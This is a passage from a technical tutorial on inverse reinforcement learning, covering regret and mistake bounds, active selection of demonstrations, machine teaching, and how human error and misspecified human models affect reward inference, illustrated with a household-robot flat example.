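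Cai and colleagues reached order d with a fast method. An AI system called Cogentic found the main result from a single prompt, and Cai and colleagues verified the proof. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the order to √d, which is the best possible. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* then achieved √d in polynomial time.

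For d = 6, the constants in the bounds matter more than their order. If the weight vector and the options have length at most 1, Cai and colleagues' bound is 125, Sakaue's is 5.1 million, and the one in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* is 31. The lower bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. The √d lower bound comes from a hard case that tests each weight once, when the learner can only guess. If the limit of 1 applies to each weight separately instead of to the length of the whole vector, the same case gives a lower bound of order d.

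Finite regret limits the number of large mistakes. With a regret bound of 31, for example, at most 62 recommendations can lose more than 0.5. The total number of mistakes can still be infinite, because losses of 1/t² in round t go on forever but add up to only about 1.64.

An installer who wants a reward estimate should also check whether the method is "proper", meaning that it fixes a set of weights before it receives the menu and recommends the best option under those weights. The methods of Dewasurendra and of *Tight Regret Bound* are improper, so there may be no single set of weights under which their recommendation is best. Cai and colleagues' method and the later polynomial-time method are both proper.

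### When some of the person's choices are wrong

Oki and Sakaue allow up to C wrong choices and prove a bound of order (C + 1)d log d. Allowing ten wrong choices makes the bound 11 times as large as allowing none. Suppose the person heats two of the available rooms each morning. If they choose correctly, every heated room is worth at least as much to them as every available room left unheated. If their choices rank the kitchen above the study, the study above the living room and the living room above the kitchen, at least one choice was wrong. The learner checks for such loops and restarts when it finds one.

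This suits a sensor that occasionally fails, but not an ordinary person. Someone with β = 2 who chooses between options that differ by 0.5 is wrong 27% of the time. Over 1,000 choices, C is about 270, and it keeps growing, so the bound soon exceeds the largest possible regret.

Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, counts the size of the errors instead. Let D be the total value the person loses by choosing badly. The learner's regret, measured against what the person actually chose, is then of order

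√d + d^(1/4) × √D

and the learner needn't know D. The person in the example loses 0.13 per choice on average, so D is about 134 after 1,000 choices. Without constants, the formula gives 21, or 0.021 per choice. After 10,000 choices, it gives 60, or 0.006 per choice. The total is no longer finite, but the learner still comes to recommend about as well as the person chooses. Cai and colleagues even keep their finite bound for a person who errs, provided that each choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation. A learner that improves beyond an unreliable person will break this condition.

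### Learn from one correct answer per question

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* covers questions that can have several correct answers. The learner answers each question, then sees one correct answer, but never finds out whether its own was also correct. It starts with a list of N candidate rewards, one of which is true.

Suppose the robot has to put the cup away. One candidate accepts only the kitchen, another accepts the kitchen or the study, and the last accepts only the study. Each has weight 1, so the two rooms get two votes each, and the robot happens to try the study. The person then puts the cup in the kitchen, and the learner updates the weights:

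- "Study only" rejects the person's answer, so its weight falls to 0.
- "Kitchen only" accepts the person's answer but rejects the robot's, so its weight doubles to 2.
- "Kitchen or study" accepts both, so its weight stays at 1.

Next time, the kitchen gets three votes and the study gets one. The total weight never rises, because the robot's answer had at least as many votes as the person's, so the learner removes at least as much weight as it adds. The true candidate never loses weight, and its weight doubles with every mistake, reaching 2^M after M mistakes. That can't exceed the starting total of N, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For a million candidates, the limit is 19, and squaring the number of candidates to a trillion raises it only to 39.

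The doubling is essential. If only the kitchen is right, the candidate "kitchen or study" still fits every demonstration, so a learner that picks any consistent candidate may keep choosing the study in new situations. Maximum likelihood over all policies that the candidates allow can fail in the same way. A simple majority vote among the consistent candidates eventually works, but on some lists of a million candidates it makes at least 499,999 mistakes.

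When the person can be wrong, the learner can no longer delete candidates. It changes each weight by a factor that depends on how bad the two answers are under that candidate:

new weight = old weight × (1 + c)^(robot's shortfall) × (1 − c)^(person's shortfall)

Here c is a step size between 0 and 1, and each shortfall is the gap to the best answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot's regret against the person is at most 2cD + (log₂ N)/c, where D is again the person's total shortfall. The step size that minimizes this bound gives 2√(2D log₂ N). Since D can't exceed the number of questions T, the bound grows no faster than √(T log N), the rate mentioned earlier.

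Suppose there are a million candidates and 10,000 questions, and the person falls short by an average of 0.1 per question, so D = 1,000. The bound is 2√(2 × 1,000 × 19.9), or about 400. That is a useful guarantee of 0.04 per question, but if the person never erred, the robot would make at most 19 mistakes in total. The learner also needs a rough value of D in advance to choose c.

### Extend the vote to continuous weights

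The flat's six weights can take any value, so no finite list of candidates can include every possible reward. Dewasurendra handles this by letting each candidate accept any option whose shortfall is below a small tolerance. A candidate close to the true reward then accepts all of the person's best choices and rejects all of the robot's clearly bad ones. Combining candidates at many levels of accuracy in one vote keeps the total shortfall finite. For six weights, the total is at most 61 when the weight and option vectors have length at most 1.

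The same idea works for repeated IRL, which needs only one level of accuracy. For a tolerance of 1 in total reward, 240 evenly spaced values per weight are enough, which gives 240⁶ candidates. Since log₂(240⁶) is about 47.4, the learner makes at most 47 mistakes. The table compares this with the other methods, all on Amin and colleagues' scale.

| Method for the flat (d = 6) | Mistakes at a tolerance of 1 | Mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1 |
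|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid (Amin and colleagues) | 535 | 729 |
| Total regret divided by the tolerance (*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*) | 4,590 | 45,900 |
| Vote over a grid, adapted from Dewasurendra | 47 | 67 |
| Lower bound (Amin and colleagues), roughly | 18 | 28 |

The vote's mistake bound has the same order as the lower bound, but the vote needs 190 trillion weights even at the looser tolerance, so an installer would have to use the ellipsoid method or a similar one. The regret method looks bad here because its guarantee also covers losses too small to count as mistakes.

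The vote is easy to compute when only one number is unknown. Dewasurendra tested this case on film ratings from ten users, with 256 menus of ten films each. The demonstration was the film the user had rated highest, which often wasn't the best one under a reward model fitted to the ratings. The learner's total shortfall averaged 3.5, against 14.8 for the demonstrations and 7.7 for a proper method. The learner can beat its demonstrator because errors in different directions partly cancel. But Dewasurendra treated the fitted model as the true reward, so the test doesn't show that users would have preferred the learner's picks.

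### Why the counts are so small

At a tolerance of 1, the general formula for a learner that explores and asks gave 16 million episodes for the flat, while the ellipsoid method makes at most 535 mistakes. Most of the 16 million episodes are needed to estimate where actions lead, whereas repeated IRL assumes that the learner already knows the environment of every task. Each mistake rules out a fixed share of the possible weights, so the count depends on log(1/ε). This advantage disappears quickly when demonstrations are noisy, as the batches for single walks show.

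The mistake bound also depends on the short list of features. If each of the 20 states had its own reward, the learner would have 19 unknown numbers, and the ellipsoid bound at the same tolerance would be 3,922 mistakes. The bound is independent of the number of states only when the reward is described by a few weights or comes from a manageable list of candidates.

That list must also contain a candidate close to the truth. For infinite lists, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that a learner may succeed when some candidate fits the demonstrations perfectly but fail when none does. In ordinary classification, where each question has one right answer, any list that can be learned in one of these cases can also be learned in the other.

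A mistake count also can't be turned into a number of days. A preference that matters in one task out of 1,000 may not cause a mistake for years. Until then, the person in repeated IRL has to check every proposal, including the correct ones, which the count leaves out.

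## Choose the demonstrations that teach most

An installer can set up a task to reveal a preference that seldom matters, instead of waiting for it to come up. In the earlier example of the cup and the kitchen, the learner needed about 21,000 walks to measure the kitchen's weight, because it could separate that weight from the cup's only on the 2% of walks without a cup. If the installer takes the cup away before every walk, about 430 walks are enough.

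In the two-objective model, this kind of selection raises q, the share of episodes with an informative action, to 1. At ρ = 0.8, raising q from 0.1 to 1 reduces the bound from 57 episodes to 5. Selection has less effect on ρ, because a person who often chooses badly will also choose badly when a robot asks. Selection therefore reduces the bound by a factor of roughly 1/q, unless the learner can also make the choices clearer.

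### Put a number on what a question is worth

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, represents the learner's uncertainty by giving every candidate reward a probability. The initial probabilities are called the prior. After each demonstration, the learner multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that reward would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. Suppose the learner starts out thinking the person is equally likely to prefer the kitchen by 0.5 or the study by 0.5, and β = 2. After one walk to the kitchen, the posterior probability that they prefer the kitchen is 73%.

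Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

expected information gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the reward were known)

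The table applies it to the person who prefers either the kitchen or the study, again with β = 2.

| Situation | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen or study, with 0.5 at stake | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Kitchen or study, with 1.5 at stake | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Locked in a storeroom, where all four actions are equally useless | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

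Tripling the stakes, for example by asking the person to choose a room for a longer stay, makes a single answer more than four times as useful. The question about the storeroom has the least predictable answer, but the learner learns nothing from it.

For longer demonstrations, the learner estimates the gain by simulation. It draws rewards from the posterior, simulates a walk under each, and compares the walk's log-probability under that reward with its log-probability averaged over all the rewards.

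The information in each answer also limits how much selection can help. If every question offers two options that differ in value by at most 0.5, and β = 2, each answer provides at most 0.16 bits. By Fano's inequality, picking the right one of 729 equally likely candidates with 95% confidence takes at least 8.7 bits. The learner therefore needs at least 55 answers, however it chooses its questions.

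### Questions that look uncertain but teach nothing

In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed starting the next demonstration where the person's actions along the way will be least predictable. This simpler rule uses only the first term of the formula above. In the flat, a learner that follows it will choose the locked storeroom, see a random action, and be no better able to predict the next one, so it will keep choosing the storeroom forever.

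*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reproduces this failure on a 6 × 6 grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. The rule always chose the jail, so the demonstrations gave the learner no useful information. With two rules based on information gain, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

Uncertainty about the reward can mislead in a subtler way. The same paper gives an example with two states and β = 2:

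- In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second is worth 1. The first action is certainly better.
- In the other state, each action is worth 3 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%, independently. Either could be better.

Lopes, Melo and Montesano's 2009 rule measures how uncertain the learner is about the person's action probabilities. It scores the first state 1.0 and the second 0.860, so the learner asks about the first, where the better action is already known. The answer would hardly help it tell 5 from 7, because the person takes the better action more than 99.9% of the time in both cases.

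The original rule sorts probabilities into ten ranges and would treat the two in this example as equal. But the problem still occurs with smaller differences. If the first action is better by 0.5, the person takes it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 1, they take it 88% of the time. Those probabilities fall into different ranges, and the score is 1.0 again.

A rule called ActiveVaR, by Brown, Cui and Niekum, asks where the current policy could lose the most value. Its weakness is that the loss may come from a later decision. Suppose the learner must choose between +2 and −2, then between +10 and −10, without knowing which option is which. With γ = 0.9, up to 2 + 9 = 11 is at stake from the first choice onwards and 10 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If episodes start at either choice equally often, a correct answer there lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5.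 Asking about the second choice would lower it to 1. (The paper prints a higher starting loss, 6 + 10γ, but its own calculation gives 6 + 5γ.)

### Ask about mistakes in the policy

A robot that only has to act well can ignore any uncertainty that wouldn't change its actions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes PAC-EIG, a rule that measures information about the robot's possible mistakes. In each state, the robot sorts every alternative to its current action into one of three classes: no better, better by less than (1 − γ)ε, or better by at least that much. It then requests the demonstration with the highest expected information gain about these classes.

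The robot needs to compare actions one at a time. Suppose its current action is worth 0 and the two others are worth 50 and −100, but it doesn't know which is which. It knows for certain that it is losing 50 by not taking the best action, so a rule based only on uncertainty about the total loss would not prompt it to ask.

The learner knows the environment and β, and the person is Boltzmann-rational. The paper proves a limit on the expected number of demonstrations in three steps:

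1. If no policy yet meets the guarantee, the robot's action in some state has a probability of at least δ/S of being worse than the best one by (1 − γ)ε or more.
2. The same action also has a probability of at least 1/A of being the best one. The person would behave differently in these two cases, so an answer in that state provides at least a minimum amount of information.
3. The learner has at most SA(A − 1) three-way classes to find out. Dividing their total uncertainty by the minimum gain limits the number of demonstrations.

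The result is

n ≤ 4 ln(3) × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

For the flat with β = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 9.1 million/(0.05 × 0.0198²), or about 465 billion demonstrations. At β = 10 it is 20 billion. Even for a person who never makes a mistake, the formula gives 182 million, although 20 answers, one per state, would be enough to determine the policy. The bound is this loose because the proof assumes that every answer provides only the minimum information. The number also grows as 1/δ, while most bounds in this field grow only as log(1/δ).

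The theorem is still useful because it proves that the learner can't get stuck as it does in the jail. But its 95% confidence is a probability under the learner's own posterior. If the prior gives almost no probability to the person's actual reward, the learner can reach 95% confidence and still be wrong.

In the experiments, the best results came from a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot expects to visit often. On 10 × 10 grids with a separate random reward in each cell and only two possible starting cells, it reached zero loss after about 50 single-action answers. By then it also met the guarantee with ε = δ = 0.1, for which the formula gives 9 trillion answers. Plain PAC-EIG did no better than ActiveVaR or a rule that seeks information about the whole reward, so the saving came from ignoring cells the robot would rarely enter. On 8 × 8 grids where episodes could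 start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both information-based rules, despite its weakness in the two-choice example.

### Single actions or whole episodes

The learner can request either the person's action in one situation or a whole walk starting from there. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on small grids, where the average walk had 8.8 steps. A walk taught more than a single answer, but less than a set of separate answers equal in number to the walk's steps. The learner can request each separate answer for the most informative situation left, while a walk also passes through situations that have little left to teach.

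On a grid with only three unknown rewards, a single answer gave almost as much information as a whole walk, because nearly all of it came from a few cells.

The choice therefore depends on how much effort each answer takes from the person. The learner will probably learn more from ten questions about ten situations in the flat than from one ten-step walk, but the person has to imagine each situation or go there. For fast activities such as driving, a few minutes in a simulator are easier than labelling hundreds of unrelated snapshots.

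### What selection saves in simulation

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment, which can reveal parts of the reward that no starting point in the original flat would. Their learner first tries each environment in turn, then picks the one that would add the most to what it has learned. Their error bound grows with the number of identifiable weights, while the bound for taking turns grows with the number of environments. With six weights and 100 arrangements of the furniture, the bounds differ by a factor of about 17.

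The measured saving was smaller. In a set of 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose among them from the start needed 20 trajectories to match one that took turns through them for 100. The version with a theoretical guarantee, which spent a third of its budget taking turns, caught up only after about 60 trajectories. When all environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them did not reduce the number of trajectories needed.

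Other simulated learners ask which of two outcomes the person prefers. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner asking random questions needed 958 answers to cut its error in predicting preferences to 10%. Choosing questions by information gain reduced this to 563 answers, and the best rule reduced it to 413. When answers were noisier, every method needed more of them, but choosing the questions became relatively more valuable.

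Choosing demonstrations only works if the learner's uncertainty is realistic. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested two fast approximations of the posterior on 8 × 8 grids. The older one produced 90% intervals that contained the true reward only 52% of the time, and the learner using it stopped improving after ten questions. The paper's own method produced intervals that contained the true reward 90% of the time, and its questions were nearly as good as those from a much slower reference method. Its questions also beat random ones in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation with too many states for the slower method.

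### What a teacher would show

A teacher who already knows the reward can choose better demonstrations than any learner can. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) look for the smallest set of error-free demonstrations that teaches the right policy when the reward is linear.

Every action in a demonstration constrains the possible weights, because it must be at least as good as each alternative. The teacher lists the constraints that define the right policy, then looks for the fewest demonstrations that together establish all of them. This is an instance of the set-cover problem from computer science.

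Brown and Niekum's example is a grid with two rows of three cells. The exit is at the top left, the top middle cell is grey, and the rest are white. With γ = 0.9, the best policy walks around the grey cell even from the top right, where the detour takes four moves instead of two. Two limits define this policy:

- The white weight is at most 0, since otherwise the person would stay and collect rewards.
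- The grey weight is at most 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 times the white weight, since otherwise the detour wouldn't be worthwhile. If a white cell costs 0.1, the grey cell must cost at least 0.254.

A walk from the bottom right establishes the limit on white. But it passes the grey cell at a point where both routes to the exit are equally long, so it shows only that grey is no better than white. A learner could watch 1,000 such walks without finding out whether to take the detour. A walk from the top right establishes both limits, so the smallest set is a single walk.

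For larger problems, Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, removes redundant limits, then repeatedly adds the demonstration that establishes the most limits not yet covered. They tested it on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action.

| Choice of demonstrations | Actions shown | States with a wrong action | Value lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
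| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 second |
| SCOT, keeping redundant limits | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 seconds |
| Random | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | – |
| Older method that shrinks the volume of possible weights | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 2.9 hours |

Random choice led to 15 times as many wrong actions as SCOT, but the value lost was still small, so most of these mistakes must have had little effect. The older method stopped too early because, if it shows two equally good actions in one state, the possible weights form a flat slice with zero volume, even though many of them remain.

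The smallest teaching set is also a lower bound for active learners, because a learner that asks its own questions still needs demonstrations that establish every limit to be sure of the policy. SCOT's 17.2 is only an estimate of this minimum, because adding the demonstration that looks best at each step can produce a larger set than necessary. Brown and Niekum say that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best solution, but that factor applies to how much a fixed number of demonstrations can cover. The number needed to cover everything can exceed the minimum by more.

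The limit also assumes that the learner takes each demonstration at face value. A learner that knows it is being taught can draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out, and Brown and Niekum's learner of this kind needed fewer demonstrations in a ball-sorting task. Human error increases the number needed. With β = 2 and a difference of 0.5, getting a single comparison right 95% of the time takes a majority vote over 11 answers.

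On 100 grids of 10 × 10 cells, ActiveVaR's questions were almost as informative as SCOT's demonstrations. Better selection rules can therefore do little to reduce the number of demonstrations needed on simple grids with perfect demonstrators.

### Questions that people can answer

Villin and colleagues' learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Their simulated demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally good. A real person would probably complain or stand still, and the learner would mistake either response for a preference.

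Some questions look informative but offer options too similar for a person to choose between. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that knows only that its user wants it to reach for a plate at between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split that range in half, the robot would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. Bisection in repeated IRL has the same problem. Information gain avoids such questions because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer, but estimating that uncertainty requires an assumed model of human error.

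In a test with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot arm, each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by an older rule designed to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions. However, they were only comparing two recorded movements, which is easier than giving a demonstration.

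*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) studied requested demonstrations directly, although its robot learned a policy rather than a reward. In the study, 26 people used a joystick to show a simulated arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. For half of them, the robot asked for demonstrations where it was most uncertain. For the rest, it started near the goal and moved gradually further away.

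The uncertainty-based requests took about 2.5 times as long as the gradual version and led to a median of 11 failed attempts, compared with 5. Only one of the 13 people who received them worked out that the robot was requesting demonstrations where it was uncertain. Reported workload didn't differ significantly, which Hou and colleagues attribute partly to the awkward joystick. The gradual version's easier starting points probably account for part of the time difference.

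Designers have tried to make the robot's questions less puzzling. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about, then asks its question. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), the robot chooses questions that also show the person what it has learned so far.

An installer should therefore compare minutes of human effort as well as numbers of demonstrations. If a requested demonstration takes 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one, the fivefold saving in the mazes shrinks to twofold. At the same ratio, the reduction from 958 answers to 413 would save no time.

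## Allow for a human who errs, varies or is still learning

When a person chooses less reliably, it is harder to tell which of two goals they have. But measuring how strongly they prefer one room to another requires some mistakes, because someone who always picks the better room shows only which room they prefer, not how strongly. As a person becomes more reliable, the number of choices needed to measure the strength of a preference therefore falls at first and then rises steeply.

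### When mistakes help

Suppose going to the kitchen is worth 1 more than going to the living room, the person is Boltzmann-rational, and the learner knows β. The person then picks the kitchen with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β)). The error in the recorded share of kitchen choices is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the share changes with the gap in value at a rate of βp(1 − p). As in the earlier single-choice example, where β = 1, dividing the error by this rate gives the error in the estimated gap, 1/√(nβ²p(1 − p)).

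Each choice therefore provides β²p(1 − p) units of information about the gap, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 100/(β²p(1 − p)) choices. The table's last column is for a learner that only has to tell a gap of 1 from a gap of −1 with 95% confidence. It uses the bound from the two-objective model.

| β | How often the person picks the better room | Choices to measure the gap | Choices to tell which room is better |
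|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,100 | 1,843 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 509 | 20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 239 | 6 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 | 2 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,030 | 1 |

At β = 0.1, the person chooses almost at random. Doubling the gap would raise the kitchen's share only from 52.5% to 55%, so it is hard to estimate the gap from the share. At β = 10, doubling the gap would change the share by less than 0.005 percentage points. The number of choices needed is lowest, at 228, when β = 2.4 and the person picks the worse room 8% of the time.

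The figure for β = 10, 22,030 choices, is about how long it takes on average for the human to make a single mistake. There is a 37% chance that the human makes none in that many choices, and the learner could then put no upper limit on the gap.

What matters is the product of β and the gap, so a very reliable person is still informative about small differences. A learner that can attach known rewards to options, as in repeated IRL, can use this. If it puts a known penalty of 0.8 on the kitchen, the remaining gap is 0.2, and about ten choices from the person with β = 10 replace the 22,030. (The approximation is rough for so few choices.)

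### When β is unknown or changes

A learner that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 will estimate the product of β and each gap correctly, but it will estimate every gap at half its true size, however many episodes it observes. The ratios between gaps remain correct, so the error doesn't affect a robot that only has to rank its options. It matters if the robot must weigh the person's preference against something on a fixed scale, such as the cost of electricity.

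A person whose reliability varies causes more trouble. Suppose the true gap is 1, and β is 5 on half the days and 1 on the other half. The person picks the kitchen 86% of the time. A learner that uses the average β of 3 will estimate the gap at 0.61. If the learner can distinguish good days from bad ones, for instance because bad days follow nights of too little sleep, it should fit a separate β to each kind.

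### Biased people can reveal more than perfect ones

People also make systematic errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They used simulation because a real person's reward function is unknown, so an estimate can't be checked against it.

Their main test used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate rewards. A learner that knew exactly how the person erred watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the probability of each candidate. For every kind of error except a distorted sense of gains and losses, seven of the eight tested, some degree of the error led to better estimates than perfect choices did. With 30 steps, the most informative person was a strong optimist, then one who treated all possible outcomes of an action as almost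 equally likely, then a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10.

Biased people were more informative because their behaviour depended more on the reward. In a driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge into another lane, and the learner had to infer which of four equally likely rewards the driver had, which is two bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so a demonstration provided 0.006 bits. A demonstration provided one bit when the driver planned three steps ahead, because that driver would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them.

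Chan and colleagues also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can identify one of arbitrarily many rewards in cases where perfect behaviour reveals nothing. But their proof relies on the person's exact action probabilities, which a learner would need unlimited data to know. The table above shows how much a learner loses when it sees only a finite number of choices, and the loss can be large.

### More data does not correct a wrong model of the person

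These benefits disappear if the learner is wrong about how the person errs. Suppose the living room is one step away and worth 0.5 on arrival, while the kitchen is two steps away and worth 0.8. The learner knows the living room's value and assumes that the person discounts with γ = 0.9, but the person is short-sighted and uses γ = 0.5. The person therefore values the kitchen at 0.5² × 0.8 = 0.2 and the living room at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With β = 1, they go to the kitchen 49% of the time. The learner concludes that the kitchen is worth 0.49, less than the living room.

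This error stays at 0.31 however many walks the learner observes. The random error shrinks as 1/√n and falls to 0.31 after about 65 choices. After that, most of the error comes from the wrong discount factor.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse errors in the learner's model of the person, assuming unlimited data. They call a model robust to an error if the learner still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Under one standard, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies; under the other, they are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust exactly when the person always behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one.

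A wrong β passes this test because it has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a positive number, which does not change the ranking of policies. The short-sighted person fails it because they behave as the model predicts for someone who prefers the living room, so a robot that plans with the inferred reward will go to the wrong room. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a related result from the same work, that the Boltzmann model leads to the right set of optimal policies only if the person takes optimal actions most often.

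In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, when the person had some other bias, sometimes estimated the reward less accurately than if it had ignored the demonstrations. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a person who could plan only four steps ahead never noticed a large reward further away, and the learner inferred from their choice of a nearer reward that the two were almost equally valuable.

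An approximate model of the person's errors often gave better estimates than the Boltzmann assumption. This held when the learner was given the kind of error but not its degree. It also held when the learner modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula, using a low discount factor for a person who stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, or the reverse. But a biased person can be more informative than a perfect one only if the learner's model of the bias is precise.

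### How much a small modelling error can cost

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the person leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure model error by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the predicted ones, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

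Their first answer is discouraging. If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, some person stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and under every reward, yet produces a squared error above half its largest possible value. The proof constructs a person who is unusually drawn to exactly the recorded actions. In their example, this person overweights a tiny range of actions by a factor of a billion, but only under certain rewards. If the range is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is about 0.02, and the person takes an action from that range about once in 1,000 times. The recording that misleads the learner is therefore rare. The theorem also doesn't cover the flat, where the four actions are discrete.

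Their second answer is a guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here c is the smallest curvature of an action's log-probability with respect to the reward parameters, and it must be above zero. This requirement excludes the peculiar person, but Hong and colleagues also found an ordinary navigation task that violates it. The formula does not include the number of demonstrations, because they assume that a learner with the correct model would recover the true parameters exactly from the data. The formula therefore limits only the systematic part of the error.

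For a single Boltzmann-rational choice, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), the information per choice from the start of this section. Suppose β = 2, the true gap is 1, and the learner knows that the gap is between 0 and 1. Then c = 0.42. The model predicts that the person goes to the kitchen 88% of the time, but the person goes there only 83% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.011, so the error in the gap is at most 0.23 by the formula. The actual error is 0.21.

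At β = 10, c is only 0.0045, and even an ordinary imperfection in the model becomes serious. Suppose the person absent-mindedly goes to the other room in 1% of cases. A learner that ignores these lapses will estimate the gap at 0.96 instead of 1 at β = 2, but at 0.46 at β = 10, because it treats each lapse as evidence that the rooms are nearly equal. A highly reliable person is thus a poor source for the size of a large preference, both because mistakes are rare and because those that do occur may have nothing to do with the preference.

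Hong and colleagues also limit the KL divergence for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

2A × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where R_max is the largest reward. For the flat with R_max = 1, assuming 0.9 for someone who uses 0.5 gives a limit of 64, and even for someone who uses 0.89 the limit is 7.3. A model that predicted all four actions equally often could never be off by more than log 4 = 1.39, so this formula can't tell an installer whether a discount factor is close enough.

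The experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward or take a longer route past lava to a better one, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The person either underestimated this randomness or was short-sighted. Hong and colleagues computed the results exactly instead of sampling walks, so there was no sampling error. The reward error grew smoothly with the error in the model of the person, and small modelling errors never led to large reward errors. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from the behaviour of a person who misjudged the engine's power.

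They then recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually changed the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The reward estimate improved as the model did. But each change brought the model directly closer to the correct one, so the test doesn't cover a designer who corrects one bias and overlooks another.

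In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a model before the reward error exceeds a given threshold, and find that very mild departures can cause very large errors. Hong and colleagues' optimistic results cover biases that shift behaviour gradually as the reward changes, while Skalse and Abate allow any departure. An installer therefore has some reason for optimism if they can name the resident's bias, but not if they know only that the model predicts well.

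### When the person is still learning

Someone who has just moved into the flat may try every room before settling on a favourite, and their early walks are a poor guide to what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a program that watches such a person. (They call the person the learner and the program the predictor. Here, "learner" still means the program.) The person sees the reward after each action, but the learner sees only the actions. They describe the person's progress in two ways:

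- The person has **vanishing average regret**. After T steps, the reward they have missed compared with always acting optimally is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T.
- The person is **Boltzmann-rational with improving estimates**. They choose according to their current estimate of each action's value, and the errors in these estimates add up to at most f(T) over T steps.

In the first case, the learner can find the best action simply by predicting that whatever the person did last is best. If the same choice repeats and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a robot that follows this prediction loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. It repeats the person's actions one step late, so it makes the same mistakes, plus at most one of its own at the start.

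If f(T) = √T, the average loss is at most (1 + √T)/T, which falls below 0.05 after 440 steps, or 440 episodes with one such choice per episode. This number depends almost entirely on how fast the person learns. If their regret grows as T^0.75 instead, the same accuracy takes about 160,000 steps, and a better method of copying the person can't reduce that.

With several states, the paper gives a total loss of at most S + f(T) for a robot that repeats the person's last action in each state, or 1,048 steps for the flat's 20 states. But this bound fails in some environments. Suppose the first action leads to either a good room or a bad one, and nobody can leave either. The person may choose correctly, while the robot, which has no data yet, guesses wrong and loses reward on every later step. This can't happen in the flat, because the person can undo every action there.

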